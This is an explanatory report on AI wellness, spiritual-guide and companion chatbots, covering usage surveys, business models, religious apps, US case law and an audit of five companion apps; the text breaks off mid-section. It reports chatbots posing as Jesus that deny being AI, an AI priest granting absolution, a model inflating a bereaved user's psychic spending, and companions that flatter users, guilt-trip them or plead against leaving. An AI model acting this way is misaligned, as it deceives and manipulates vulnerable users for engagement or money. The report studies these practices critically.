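# Oversight of AI wellness coaches, spiritual guides and self-help companions

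## The products, who uses them and how they make money

AI wellness coaches, spiritual guides and self-help companions are chatbots that people use for emotional support, life advice or religious guidance. Their makers sell them as tools for personal growth or as company, and mostly avoid the word "treatment". This wording affects which legal requirements apply. A psychotherapist needs a licence, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, regulates software sold to treat depression. A company that offers a chatbot for stress usually faces neither requirement, although its users may tell the chatbot the same things they would have told a therapist.

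The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five such apps. Replika, one of the older apps, had half a million downloads in April 2020, early in the pandemic, which was its best month up to that point. Since then, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have drawn far more people with the same troubles than the specialised apps have.

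### How such an app works

Nearly all of these products run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and writes replies. Small app companies cannot afford to train a strong model, so they usually pay OpenAI, Google or another developer for access to one, or download a model that its developer has released for others to run.

Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model is also stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026, *Irresponsible Counselors*).

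The impression of a lasting character therefore depends on the text the app sends to the model with each message. Suppose a user writes that she slept badly again. Before her message, the app inserts a system prompt, hidden instructions that might set a name, a warm tone and a list of subjects to avoid. It adds notes about her from a database, perhaps that her brother is ill and that she dislikes breathing exercises. It also adds as much of the recent conversation as fits into the context window, the limit on how much text the model can process at once. The model then writes a reply based on all of this text. Filters, often smaller models or lists of phrases, check the message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user, and can replace the reply with a crisis line's number.

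Bertina and Shakeri conclude that responsibility for the advice blurs across model designers, service providers, regulators and the user. That is fair for a single odd sentence, since nobody can trace exactly why the model produced it, but much less convincing for the product as a whole. Somebody at the company wrote the system prompt, decided what the database keeps and set when a filter is triggered, and a regulator can ask to see each of those decisions.

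### The kinds of product

Coaching and habit apps are closest to ordinary self-improvement, covering sleep, exercise, goals and motivation. Whoop Coach, which the maker of the Whoop fitness band launched in 2023 using OpenAI's technology, answers wearers' questions about their sleep and training data.

Self-help and mood apps deal with stress, anxiety and low mood. Examples include Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, and Slingshot AI's Ash, which *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes as an AI therapy app. Coaching and mood apps both usually count as wellness apps, meaning products for mood, habits, stress or personal growth that don't claim to diagnose or treat an illness. Some advertising is hard to reconcile with that definition. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026), a newsletter article from the consumer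 group Public Citizen, cites a 2025 consumer ranking of 13 chatbots for emotional support, some of which offered a "free personal AI therapist" or "clinical-grade mental health support".

An AI companion has a lasting persona and is designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Luka's Replika lets the user build a single character and shows it in its own room. Nomi also starts with one character but lets subscribers add others. HiWaifu specialises in anime characters and, like Character.AI, offers a marketplace of personas. Luka reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Such a total does not distinguish people who talk to the app every night from people who tried it once.

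Spiritual guide apps give religious, astrological or psychic guidance, sometimes in the voice of a holy figure.

General-purpose assistants have far more users than any of these products. More than 800 million people a week used OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2025. It has a free version, and its Plus subscription cost $20 a month when OpenAI introduced it in February 2023. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Asked in May 2026 which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Google's Gemini and 1% Character.AI. In the same group, 26% had used AI to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, so much of the demand for spiritual guidance probably also goes to general-purpose assistants. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that 74.3% of a separate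 sample of 354 people who get emotional support from generative AI used ChatGPT.

One assistant can fill every role in this list. In the national sample in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025), 34% said they use generative AI as a motivational coach, 33% for emotional support, 30% as a substitute therapist and 26% as a friend. A rule that applies only to products labeled "companion" or "therapy" will miss most of the conversations it is meant to cover.

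### How many people use AI this way

Published estimates run from about 2% to more than 50%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

The most solid figure for American adults comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. One in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

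Rainie and Husser report a far higher figure than Pew, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". But the category is broad. Newsday reported that it included people seeking entertainment as well as relationship advice, romantic chat or connection when alone. Of the 27%, 32% had discussed their feelings with AI in the past six months and 38% had sought personal advice. Those shares equal roughly 9% and 10% of adult internet users, almost the same as Pew's result.

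Question wording affects the results even within one survey. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users to choose among three descriptions, 17% said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% called it just a tool. Yet a third of the same people consider their AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). People are evidently more likely to call AI a friend when asked about friendship separately than when "tool" is one of the options.

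*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. Pew's figure of one in ten is lower partly because it covers all adults. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so Pew's figure amounts to about one in five chatbot users. The study Gawel describes also counted coping advice and other kinds of help, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

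Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults in a December 2025 George Mason University survey used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. This high estimate deserves little weight because two months later Pew, with ten times the sample, found that about the same share used chatbots for any purpose. HealthDay (2026) reports a lower figure, one in four adults, from a much larger West Health-Gallup survey in late 2025, but that question also covered information about physical health.

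The best source on young people is RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Pew's figure for teenagers is 12% (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026). Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", which sounds more serious than help with feeling nervous, and RAND's sample includes 18- to 21-year-olds, who use chatbots for this more than younger teenagers do. The widely quoted claim that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite, and it includes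 anyone who had used one even once. A third of the teenagers used them for social purposes such as conversation practice, emotional support, role-play or romance.

Estimates of how many people in Britain use AI for emotional purposes depend on the period measured. According to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that 33% of about 2,000 people had used AI for "emotional purposes" in the past year, while 5% had used a bot designed as a friend or romantic partner. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports that an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week.

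Studies of chat logs give the lowest estimates of personal use. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, though, 1.9% is nearly 50 million.

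The figures of 1.9% of messages and 10% of adults are compatible, because one counts messages and the other counts people. Someone who sends a thousand messages a year about recipes and spreadsheets, and twenty about a divorce, would answer "yes" in a survey, but only about 2% of their messages would be personal. Log figures also depend on how a personal conversation is defined. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, once estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that they involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked instead for people asking what they should do in their own lives, and found that about 6% of conversations in a sample from March and April 2026 fit that description. Career and money questions made up 37% of those, and relationship questions only 12%.

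Logs have limits too. OpenAI's continuing usage series leaves out users who declare an age under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having their chats used for training (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator might particularly want to know about these two groups' private conversations. Both companies also rely on automated classifiers, which can put a conversation in the wrong category.

Journalists and lawyers often repeat a ranking that made "therapy and companionship" the top use of generative AI in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) notes that the ranking rests mainly on anonymous Reddit posts. People post about what moved or surprised them, and rarely about routine tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that these uses matter to people, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

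The better surveys suggest that about one American adult in ten, and about one in five people in their teens and twenties, has used AI for emotional support or advice. Many of them have also had professional care. Of the 354 users in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls*, 61% had received mental health care at some point and 18.6% were receiving it at the time. Cost plays a part for others. Among recent users of AI for health information in the Gallup survey, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

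### What earns the money

The companies make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, per-minute charges, advertising and data. Many combine several of these sources, and each source makes a different kind of behaviour profitable.

A company that sells subscriptions makes money when customers renew. Each reply the model writes costs the company money, so under a flat fee the customers who talk most may be the least profitable, and the ideal customer talks moderately and never cancels. Memory helps retain customers, because a chatbot that has stored two years of details about a user's life is hard to replace. Some companies reserve longer memory or extra characters for paying customers. Subscriptions can also reward usefulness, since people keep paying for things that help them. Revenue looks the same whether customers stay because the app helps them or because it is hard to replace, so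 an outsider cannot judge a wellness app by how long its customers stay.

Companies that sell in-app currency benefit from frequent small purchases. Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, sets tasks that change daily and has a game centre with slot-machine games. Charging by the minute, as telephone psychic lines have long done, rewards long sessions most directly, because the company earns more from a distressed user who feels unable to end the conversation than from one who gets a clear answer and leaves.

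Advertising revenue depends on holding users' attention. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters when the user closes a chat. A larger development is that OpenAI began building an advertising business in 2026. In OpenAI's own sample of 100,000 conversations, work-related messages fell steadily as a share of consumer ChatGPT use between July 2024 and December 2025. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes this shift as a possible gain for the new business. A personal conversation, such as one about a failing marriage, reveals more about what the user might buy than a request for an Excel formula does.

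Even without advertisements, conversations are valuable to developers, who can train later models on them. OpenAI has to exclude people who "opted out" from its usage statistics, which indicates that consumer accounts share data by default. Worst Pills, Best Pills notes that wellness and companion chatbots also escape the privacy rules that would apply to an FDA-approved device. If a teenager has confided only in a chatbot, the company may hold the only record of what they disclosed.

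### What the advertising promises and the company disclaims

Companies can try to attract customers by promising relief while avoiding promises of treatment, which attract regulators. Earkick's wording changes in 2025, which Shastri followed for the Associated Press, are an example.

Earkick at first avoided calling its panda chatbot a therapist, but adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. By September 2025 its website described the chatbot as "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey". Late that month, after Illinois and Nevada had banned AI treatment of mental health, Earkick dropped the therapy and medical terms and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive and co-founder, Karin Andrea Stephan, maintained throughout that "we're not diagnosing".

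Shastri mentions the change of label but no change to the software. Someone who downloaded the panda app in August as a counsellor for anxiety could have found it presented as a self-care chatbot in October. The label matters because a maker's claims largely determine a product's intended use, and therefore whether it is a medical device. Ash took the opposite course in Illinois, blocking new users and complaining to them in a message that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

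The gap between what these products promise and what they disclaim is widest in an emergency. Earkick lets users set up a "panic button" that contacts someone they trust, and its chatbot nudges them towards a therapist if their mental health worsens. But Stephan said the company had never designed it as a suicide prevention app, and that nobody would call the police if a user told the chatbot about thoughts of self-harm.

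## Apps that act as spiritual guides

Religious apps make some of the same promises as wellness apps. Bible Chat, a Christian app, has a "Panic Button" that starts a breathing exercise, and its App Store listing offers to "Support Your Mental Health". But a user who dislikes advice about her marriage can dismiss it more easily if it comes from a wellness coach than if she thinks it comes from God.

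Spiritual guidance apps differ in how much spiritual authority they claim. Study tools find and explain passages of scripture. Other chatbots speak in the first person as a holy figure, while horoscope and psychic services claim to read the user's character or future.

### From scripture search to paid calls with Jesus

Many study tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of texts for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them. Ansari Chat does this with the Quran and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), and its developers have published the code. Such openness is unusual, according to Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*. Many commercial services, such as IslamicGPT, reveal little about their data or models. Some governments run their own services.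 The United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council has a chatbot that answers common questions from a fixed body of approved texts. (A fatwa is a scholar's ruling on a question of Islamic law.)

Spiritual guide apps include Deen Buddy for Muslims and Vedas AI for Hindus, and most present themselves as interfaces with scripture, according to eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?*. The Catholic app Hallow, best known for recorded prayers, at one point outranked Netflix, Instagram and TikTok in Apple's App Store. BuddhaBot, from Kyoto University, is much smaller. Its developers trained it on early Buddhist scriptures and later added ChatGPT, but they offer it only on request, and one group in Bhutan has access.

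Text With Jesus, made by Catloaf Software, offers chats with Jesus, Mary, Joseph and nearly all the apostles. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The app makes clear that it uses AI, but its Jesus and Moses characters did not confirm this when asked directly. Catloaf's chief executive, Stephane Peter, told the news agency AFP that GPT-5 stays in character better than earlier models and can deny more forcefully that it is a bot.

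Just Like Me sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus for $1.99 a minute, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes, as KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* reports. The avatar remembers earlier calls. The company says it trained the model on the King James Bible and on sermons, but has not named the preachers. Its chief executive, Chris Breed, said users feel "a little accountable to the AI" and form an attachment to it.

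A horoscope app starts with a checkable calculation of where the planets were when the user was born, but nobody can check the interpretation it then writes. Psychic services also sell readings that nobody can check. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought a case involving one of them, Nebula. General-purpose assistants can also encourage people to spend money on psychic readings. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) posed as a bereaved woman who wanted to fit weekly sessions with a medium into her budget. Alibaba's Qwen3 model drew up a table that raised her spending on the medium from $150 to $600.

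### How many people use Bible Chat

Published totals for Bible Chat range from 10 million to 400 million. The company's App Store listing and website give only "millions". The closest thing to a first-hand download count comes from the founder, who stated in TechRound's *Tell us about The Bible Chat* that the app had passed 10 million downloads and 5 million monthly users. The Romanian site start-up.ro reported 10 million users a year after launch.

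Later totals are higher. The Week's *Prayer apps* repeats a claim of more than 25 million users. EY's *Laurențiu Bălașa and Marius Iordache*, a 2026 award profile of the founders, gives 40 million, with about 1 million active each day. The totals could all be right, since cumulative totals only rise.

*Millionen Menschen suchen online spirituelle Führung, Gebete und Trost* (Aeschlimann, 2025) gives a figure of 400 million installations, which is ten times what EY reported the following year and is probably a slip for 40 million. YouVersion, an older Bible app, needed almost 20 years to reach a billion downloads, according to *Bible app marks a billion downloads* (Randall, 2025). That makes it hard to accept Bible Chat's claim to be the world's most popular faith app, at least by downloads.

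Bible Chat's website says the app is "completely free to use", but according to its App Store listing, only subscribers get unlimited conversations. They pay $4.99 a week on the shortest plan, or about $260 over a year. The website also says that about 5% of users subscribe and that the app runs at a loss. Appfigures' *This is How to Drive Demand for The Oldest Book* (2025) estimated its net revenue at $750,000 in March 2025.

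### Verhoef's five Jesus chatbots

Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, asked five Jesus chatbots six questions for the paper *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots’ challenge for theology*. In an article for general readers that Stuff republished, Verhoef calls the chatbots "five of the best-known and most used" but gives no usage figures, so they are better treated as prominent examples than as a representative sample.

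| Chatbot | Developer | Reply when asked who it was |
|---|---|---|
| AI Jesus | SupremeChaos | "I am Jesus Christ." |
| Virtual Jesus | AllStars Productions LLC | "I am Jesus Christ, the Son of God" |
| Jesus AI | Mike Furman | "I am Jesus, son of God." |
| Text With Jesus | Catloaf Software, LLC | "I am Jesus Christ, here to share love" |
| Ask Jesus | WeBible (Chowon in South Korea) | "I am but a humble vessel" |

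The web page introductions were often more modest than the chats. AI Jesus's page describes a character "fully aware of his existence as an AI", yet the character introduced itself as Jesus Christ without qualification. A disclaimer at the bottom of the Text With Jesus page says the app does not claim to give divine insights.

No church had developed or endorsed any of the five chatbots. All carried advertising, and Text With Jesus also sold subscriptions. Verhoef argues that developers who depend on advertising will gradually steer their chatbots towards whichever theology is most popular. The worry is reasonable, but the study does not show this happening. Three of the free chatbots said plainly that hell exists when asked, while Text With Jesus, the only one with a paid tier, stressed God's love instead. One answer from each of five chatbots is too little evidence to confirm or refute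 Verhoef's argument.

### What the accuracy tests found

A single confident answer about Islamic law can mislead, because the correct answer can depend on which school the user follows. For example, two of the four main Sunni schools support holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, and the other two reject it. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents 960 question-and-answer pairs based on such rulings. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the six models tested, but answered only 46% correctly in English and 28% in Arabic.

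*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) set harder tasks drawn from 38 texts across seven schools of Islamic law. The best of nine models answered correctly 67.65% of the time and made things up in 21.25% of its answers. When a question contained a false assumption, six of the nine accepted it more than 40% of the time. The models had to answer from memory, so a product that looks up the texts might do better.

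A religious brand doesn't guarantee religious accuracy. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) compared Ansari, an Islamic assistant, with plain GPT-4o. Ansari won more of the side-by-side comparisons of tone and depth, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher on Islamic accuracy (3.93 against 3.68 out of 5) and on citations.

Kadous and colleagues tested models' advice rather than their knowledge of religion. They wrote 555 dilemmas across eight traditions, one of them secular, and scored five models from −1 (advice against the user's tradition) to +1. A simulated user pushed back after each first answer. When the user had not mentioned a religion, advice to Catholics and Sunni Muslims averaged −0.03 by the end of the conversation. One sentence stating the user's faith raised this to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. The models evidently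 had more knowledge of these religions than they used by default, when they answered like secular counsellors and treated guilt as something to relieve and vows as open to renegotiation.

The scoring standard is open to dispute because it rewards loyalty to a tradition's texts, which is different from good care. In one dilemma, a practising Catholic has to decide whether a dying father should have an assisted death. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's opposition and recommended palliative care and a priest. When the user then asked it to set faith aside, it replied that the father's own choice carries great weight in secular ethics, and its score fell from +1 to −1. But the user had asked for a secular answer, and believers are entitled to wonder how a question looks from outside their religion.

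*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) comes closer to measuring care. Its 120 Christian scenarios include one about a spouse who feels unsafe at home and hears that church teaching on submission means staying. Automated judges marked 25 of 2,198 answers from 14 models without special instructions as failing to refer the user to help. Many of the 2,198 answers concerned doctrine and involved no danger, so the failure rate in real emergencies must be higher. Adding instructions that covered when to recommend outside help, among other topics, raised the average score for such referrals from 85.9 to 96.7 out of 100. Language models did the scoring in both studies, and Chao's judges were probably lenient, since simulated reviewers from five denominations gave marks about nine points lower overall.

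Models also treat religions unequally. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with questions about switching between 14 religious identities, in both directions. On average, the models encouraged people to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh and discouraged them from leaving those religions. They discouraged people from becoming atheists, agnostics or Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged them to leave those groups. The differences were in tone, and no model openly urged anyone to convert.

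There is less evidence on how users respond. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) liked getting guidance from something outside their social circle because it did not threaten how others saw them, but several were uneasy about using AI in prayer itself. One feared that debating with an AI "may position the system between the user and God". Interviews like these cannot show how months of use affect someone's faith or mental health.

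### Authority, secrecy and payment

Patrick Lashinsky, who runs ChatwithGod, a website with a chatbot that speaks as God, said the most common question its users ask is whether they are really talking to God. When a *New York Times* reporter asked the chatbot the same question, it answered "Greetings, my child", according to The Week. Some people come to see a chatbot as divine even when its makers did not intend this.

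The advice is also hard to check. A user can look up a quoted verse, or find out within a week whether a sleep tip works, but she can't look up whether God wants her to forgive her brother. Aeschlimann describes a German documentary in which a couple who had lost a child asked an AI pastor why it had happened. It suggested that the purpose might have been to make them more sensitive to life's fragility. The woman was in tears and said she felt she was talking to a real person.

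People who confess to an app may not get the secrecy they would get from a priest. Catholic law forbids a priest to reveal what he hears in confession, and US states protect many confidential conversations with clergy from disclosure in court. These protections apply to clergy, so they probably wouldn't cover a software company. In 2024 the ministry Catholic Answers launched an AI priest, Father Justin, which granted users absolution, although only a real priest can do so. It also told a journalist that Gatorade could be used for an emergency baptism. Catholic Answers removed the character's priestly title within days.

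According to the App Store listing for Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus*, which has an age rating of 4+, "user content" may be used to track people across other companies' apps and websites. That category could include what people type, but the listing does not specify. In Europe, data about religious belief has special legal protection.

Catloaf Software sells a "Forever Premium" plan for $199.99 and extra credits for voice messages from biblical figures. Clergy also depend on believers' money, but they rarely charge by the minute. For a believer, a prompt to buy more time with a character that claims to be Jesus can carry religious weight that an ordinary upgrade offer lacks.

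### What believers and scholars say

The best argument for these apps is that many people have nobody else to ask. About 40 million Americans have left churches in recent decades, and an app may be an easier first step back than walking into a service. Rabbi Jonathan Romain of Maidenhead Synagogue in England makes a similar point about a generation that has never entered a church or synagogue. Thomas Schlag, a theologian at the University of Zurich, told Aeschlimann that people hesitate to contact a pastor. Ahmad says chatbots lower barriers of language and cost for Muslims. Apps also answer at once. Nica, a 28-year-old Anglican from the Philippines, consults ChatGPT almost daily about passing questions on the Bible, although she has a congregation and spiritual mentors and her pastor wants her to stop.

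Some objections are theological. A 2025 column in Scottish Baptist College's *chaplains log* compares AI Jesuses to the handmade idols that Isaiah mocks. Cameron Pak, a Christian software engineer who reviews such apps, says AI cannot pray for anyone because it is not alive. The Buddhist scholar Peter Hershock worries about software that removes effort from a practice in which effort is essential. Some Muslims ask whether Islam's limits on depicting human figures rule out AI altogether.

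Other critics worry about the effect on religious learning and community. Rabbi Gilah Langner told AFP that Jewish law has many interpretations and that Jews need other Jews to connect them to it. Ahmad argues that Islamic scholars treat disagreement between schools as legitimate and tie their rulings to a known line of interpretation, whereas a chatbot tends to give one smooth answer that nobody is accountable for. Schlag objects that chatbots don't contradict people. Ryan Beck, chief technology officer of Pray.com, agrees that these chatbots are generally "yes men" but sees no harm in a little affirmation.

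Several developers have shown restraint. The makers of Emi Jido, an AI that a Zen priest ordained in 2024, have withheld it because of ethical questions. St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne ran an AI Jesus as a temporary experiment, and its organiser told ABC News that any return would need deeper thought (*Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*).

A government can act on complaints about hidden sources, undisclosed AI and billing, but not on the charge of idolatry, which would require it to decide whose religion is right.

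### What Ballard and Nally mean for software

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors accused leaders of the "I AM" movement of mail fraud for raising money through false claims, including claims of miraculous healing. The trial judge told the jury to decide only whether the defendants sincerely believed their claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed that the jury could not judge the truth of religious beliefs. The majority did not fully examine the sincerity test, but later courts have relied on it. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, would have dismissed the case because he doubted that a jury could judge whether a belief was sincere without judging whether it was credible.

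Ballard gives software companies substantial protection for religious content. A court could not decide whether an app's account of salvation is correct, and an agency that adopted FaithfulBench as a legal standard would be ruling on what Islam or Catholicism requires. Such rulings would be hard to make even among Protestants. For the benchmark's Protestant module, Kadous and colleagues had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions from the texts of seven Protestant traditions, and the answers disagreed in substance on 16% of the questions.

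The protection is much weaker for claims about the product. Bible Chat says it built the first AI "trained exclusively on the Bible" and has a council of clergy to guide it. Both are ordinary factual claims, but the one about training is doubtful. The Bible has under a million words, far too few to teach a model fluent conversation. The page that makes the claim also says the app uses retrieval, so the company may only mean that the software looks up its answers in the Bible.

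When a chatbot claims to be Jesus, any test of sincerity has to apply to the people selling it, because the software has no beliefs. Catloaf says in a disclaimer that its app has no divine consciousness, which makes it hard for the company to defend the character's claim as a sincere belief. Its better defence is that users understand they are taking part in role-play, although ChatwithGod's most common question suggests that some do not. A seller who truly believed that a spirit spoke through the software would be harder to challenge, but a court could still require them to disclose that a computer writes the replies.

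In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professionals. Kenneth Nally, who was 24, killed himself in 1979 after receiving counselling from pastors at his California church. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to professionals, although he had seen several doctors. The court reasoned that the pastors did not have the kind of control over Nally that a hospital has over a patient, and it feared that liability would discourage people from offering help. It also noted that the state legislature had exempted clergy from licensing rules, and that the variety of religious counselling made a common standard difficult to write. Two justices would have recognised a limited duty, but found no evidence that the pastors had breached it.

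The point about control helps app companies, since an app cannot hold anyone in a safe place. The rest of the reasoning applies poorly to apps. The licensing exemption was for clergy, and no church backs the chatbots in Verhoef's study. Fear of liability might deter a volunteer from comforting a grieving neighbour, but a company that charges $1.99 a minute can pay for safety testing and insurance. A common standard is also easier to write for software, because an app can show a crisis line's number without taking a position on doctrine. Chao's results suggest that written instructions alone can prevent many missed referrals.

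*Nally* also binds only California courts, and it concerned what human counsellors failed to do. A family suing an app company could instead claim that the company designed a defective product, which *Nally* did not address. Legislatures can create the duty that the court declined to impose, as some states have for companion chatbots.

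## How design creates attachment and what it does to users

A family that sues over a defective design has to show which part of the design caused the harm. Researchers have described in detail the features that keep people talking to companion apps, but know much less about how months of use affect them. The evidence of harm is clearest among heavy users, but even there it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made them unhappy or they were already unhappy when they turned to it.

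### An audit of five companion apps

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps. From these, they chose the five most-used apps that focus on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed the same script in each app, which meant signing up, creating a character, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and cancelling. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what messages would arrive. At least two members of the team then reviewed the recordings separately and marked whatever matched written definitions.

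The annotators marked 276 dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A typical one is a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X for declining. They also marked 171 features that made the software seem human. These totals depend on judgement, and the annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 dark patterns that fell outside the established categories, for example over whether it is manipulative to reward users for inviting friends. The script covers only a new user's first days, so the audit cannot show how users respond to these designs.

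### Features that bring users back

Attachment starts with the persona, whose looks, age, voice and life story users can choose. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, as in a dating profile. More than a third of the human-like features in the audit implied inner states such as emotions or hunger. Someone who has spent time creating a companion has a reason to return to it. Companies also use the persona to make money. Replika's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys it something, and Paradot charges more for white skin tones than for any others.

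Memory makes the character seem to know the user. It also encourages disclosure, because a chatbot that remembers a user's sick brother can ask how he is. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem written to draw out more personal details. Paradot tells users that the character is forming memories, then shows an upgrade offer to anyone who clicks to read them.

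The companies promise little to users who confide in them. Linky's and Nomi's privacy policies let the companies use personal data for "any purpose", and HiWaifu's terms don't make clear whether other companies receive users' messages. Paradot's store listing offers "support, companionship, solace", but under the terms of all five apps, users appear to be solely responsible for what the model writes and for their own safety. All the terms except Replika's also let the company change them immediately and without notice.

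Characters in the audit claimed a bond with the user almost at once and expressed vulnerability and longing from the first conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a companion that seems afraid of abandonment can make users feel responsible for it. A friendship between people can fade when one of them moves away, but a chatbot stays available for as long as the company runs it, so the user has to decide to end the relationship. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer log in.

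Knox and colleagues offer these links as hypotheses, but real conversations contain examples of them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed a set of chat logs in which one woman told her companion, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. A customer who feels guilty about staying away is unlikely to cancel. But she had also told Alaric that it had helped keep her alive, so the relationship seems to have done her good as well.

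Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It arises partly because developers train models towards replies that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them. A user who describes her quarrels with her husband may hear every time that she was right. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that companies have a commercial reason not to correct this, since agreeable chatbots bring people back.

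Warmth is different from sycophancy, because a warm reply can still disagree. The two are easy to confuse when a company changes its model's tone. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported that an OpenAI update had made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational, and warned that this could be dangerous for isolated people. It is uncertain how much sycophancy adds to attachment, because the main trials of chatbots and well-being did not vary how often the chatbot agreed with people. Attachment evidently does not require flattery. In the Nguyen logs, a character called Gackt kept telling a user that her relationship problems came from her own emotional patterns, and she protested but went on confiding in it.

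Unprompted messages bring users back to an app after they have put the phone down. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and did not make clear which came from AI characters and which from other people. Users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Other apps sent messages in which the character expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for switching notifications on. Each time a user returns, the company has another chance to show an advertisement or an offer.

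Rewards make daily visits a habit. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky does this on its subscription screen, so users see the prices as they collect it. All three apps also assign the relationship a level. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. In-app currency also hides how much real money users are spending, and it tends to leave them with a small balance, which gives them a reason to come back. Rauh and colleagues point out that these features undermine the claim that the apps let people practise realistic social interaction, since human friends do not award points.

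### When the user says goodbye

At the end of the audit, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked for the reason. HiWaifu's was mildly reproachful, then walked away. Each of these was a single message, but De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had already tested on a larger scale how companions respond when a user leaves.

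Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the software a signal that they are about to leave. On Flourish, a wellness app, users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations, and the share could exceed half in longer conversations.

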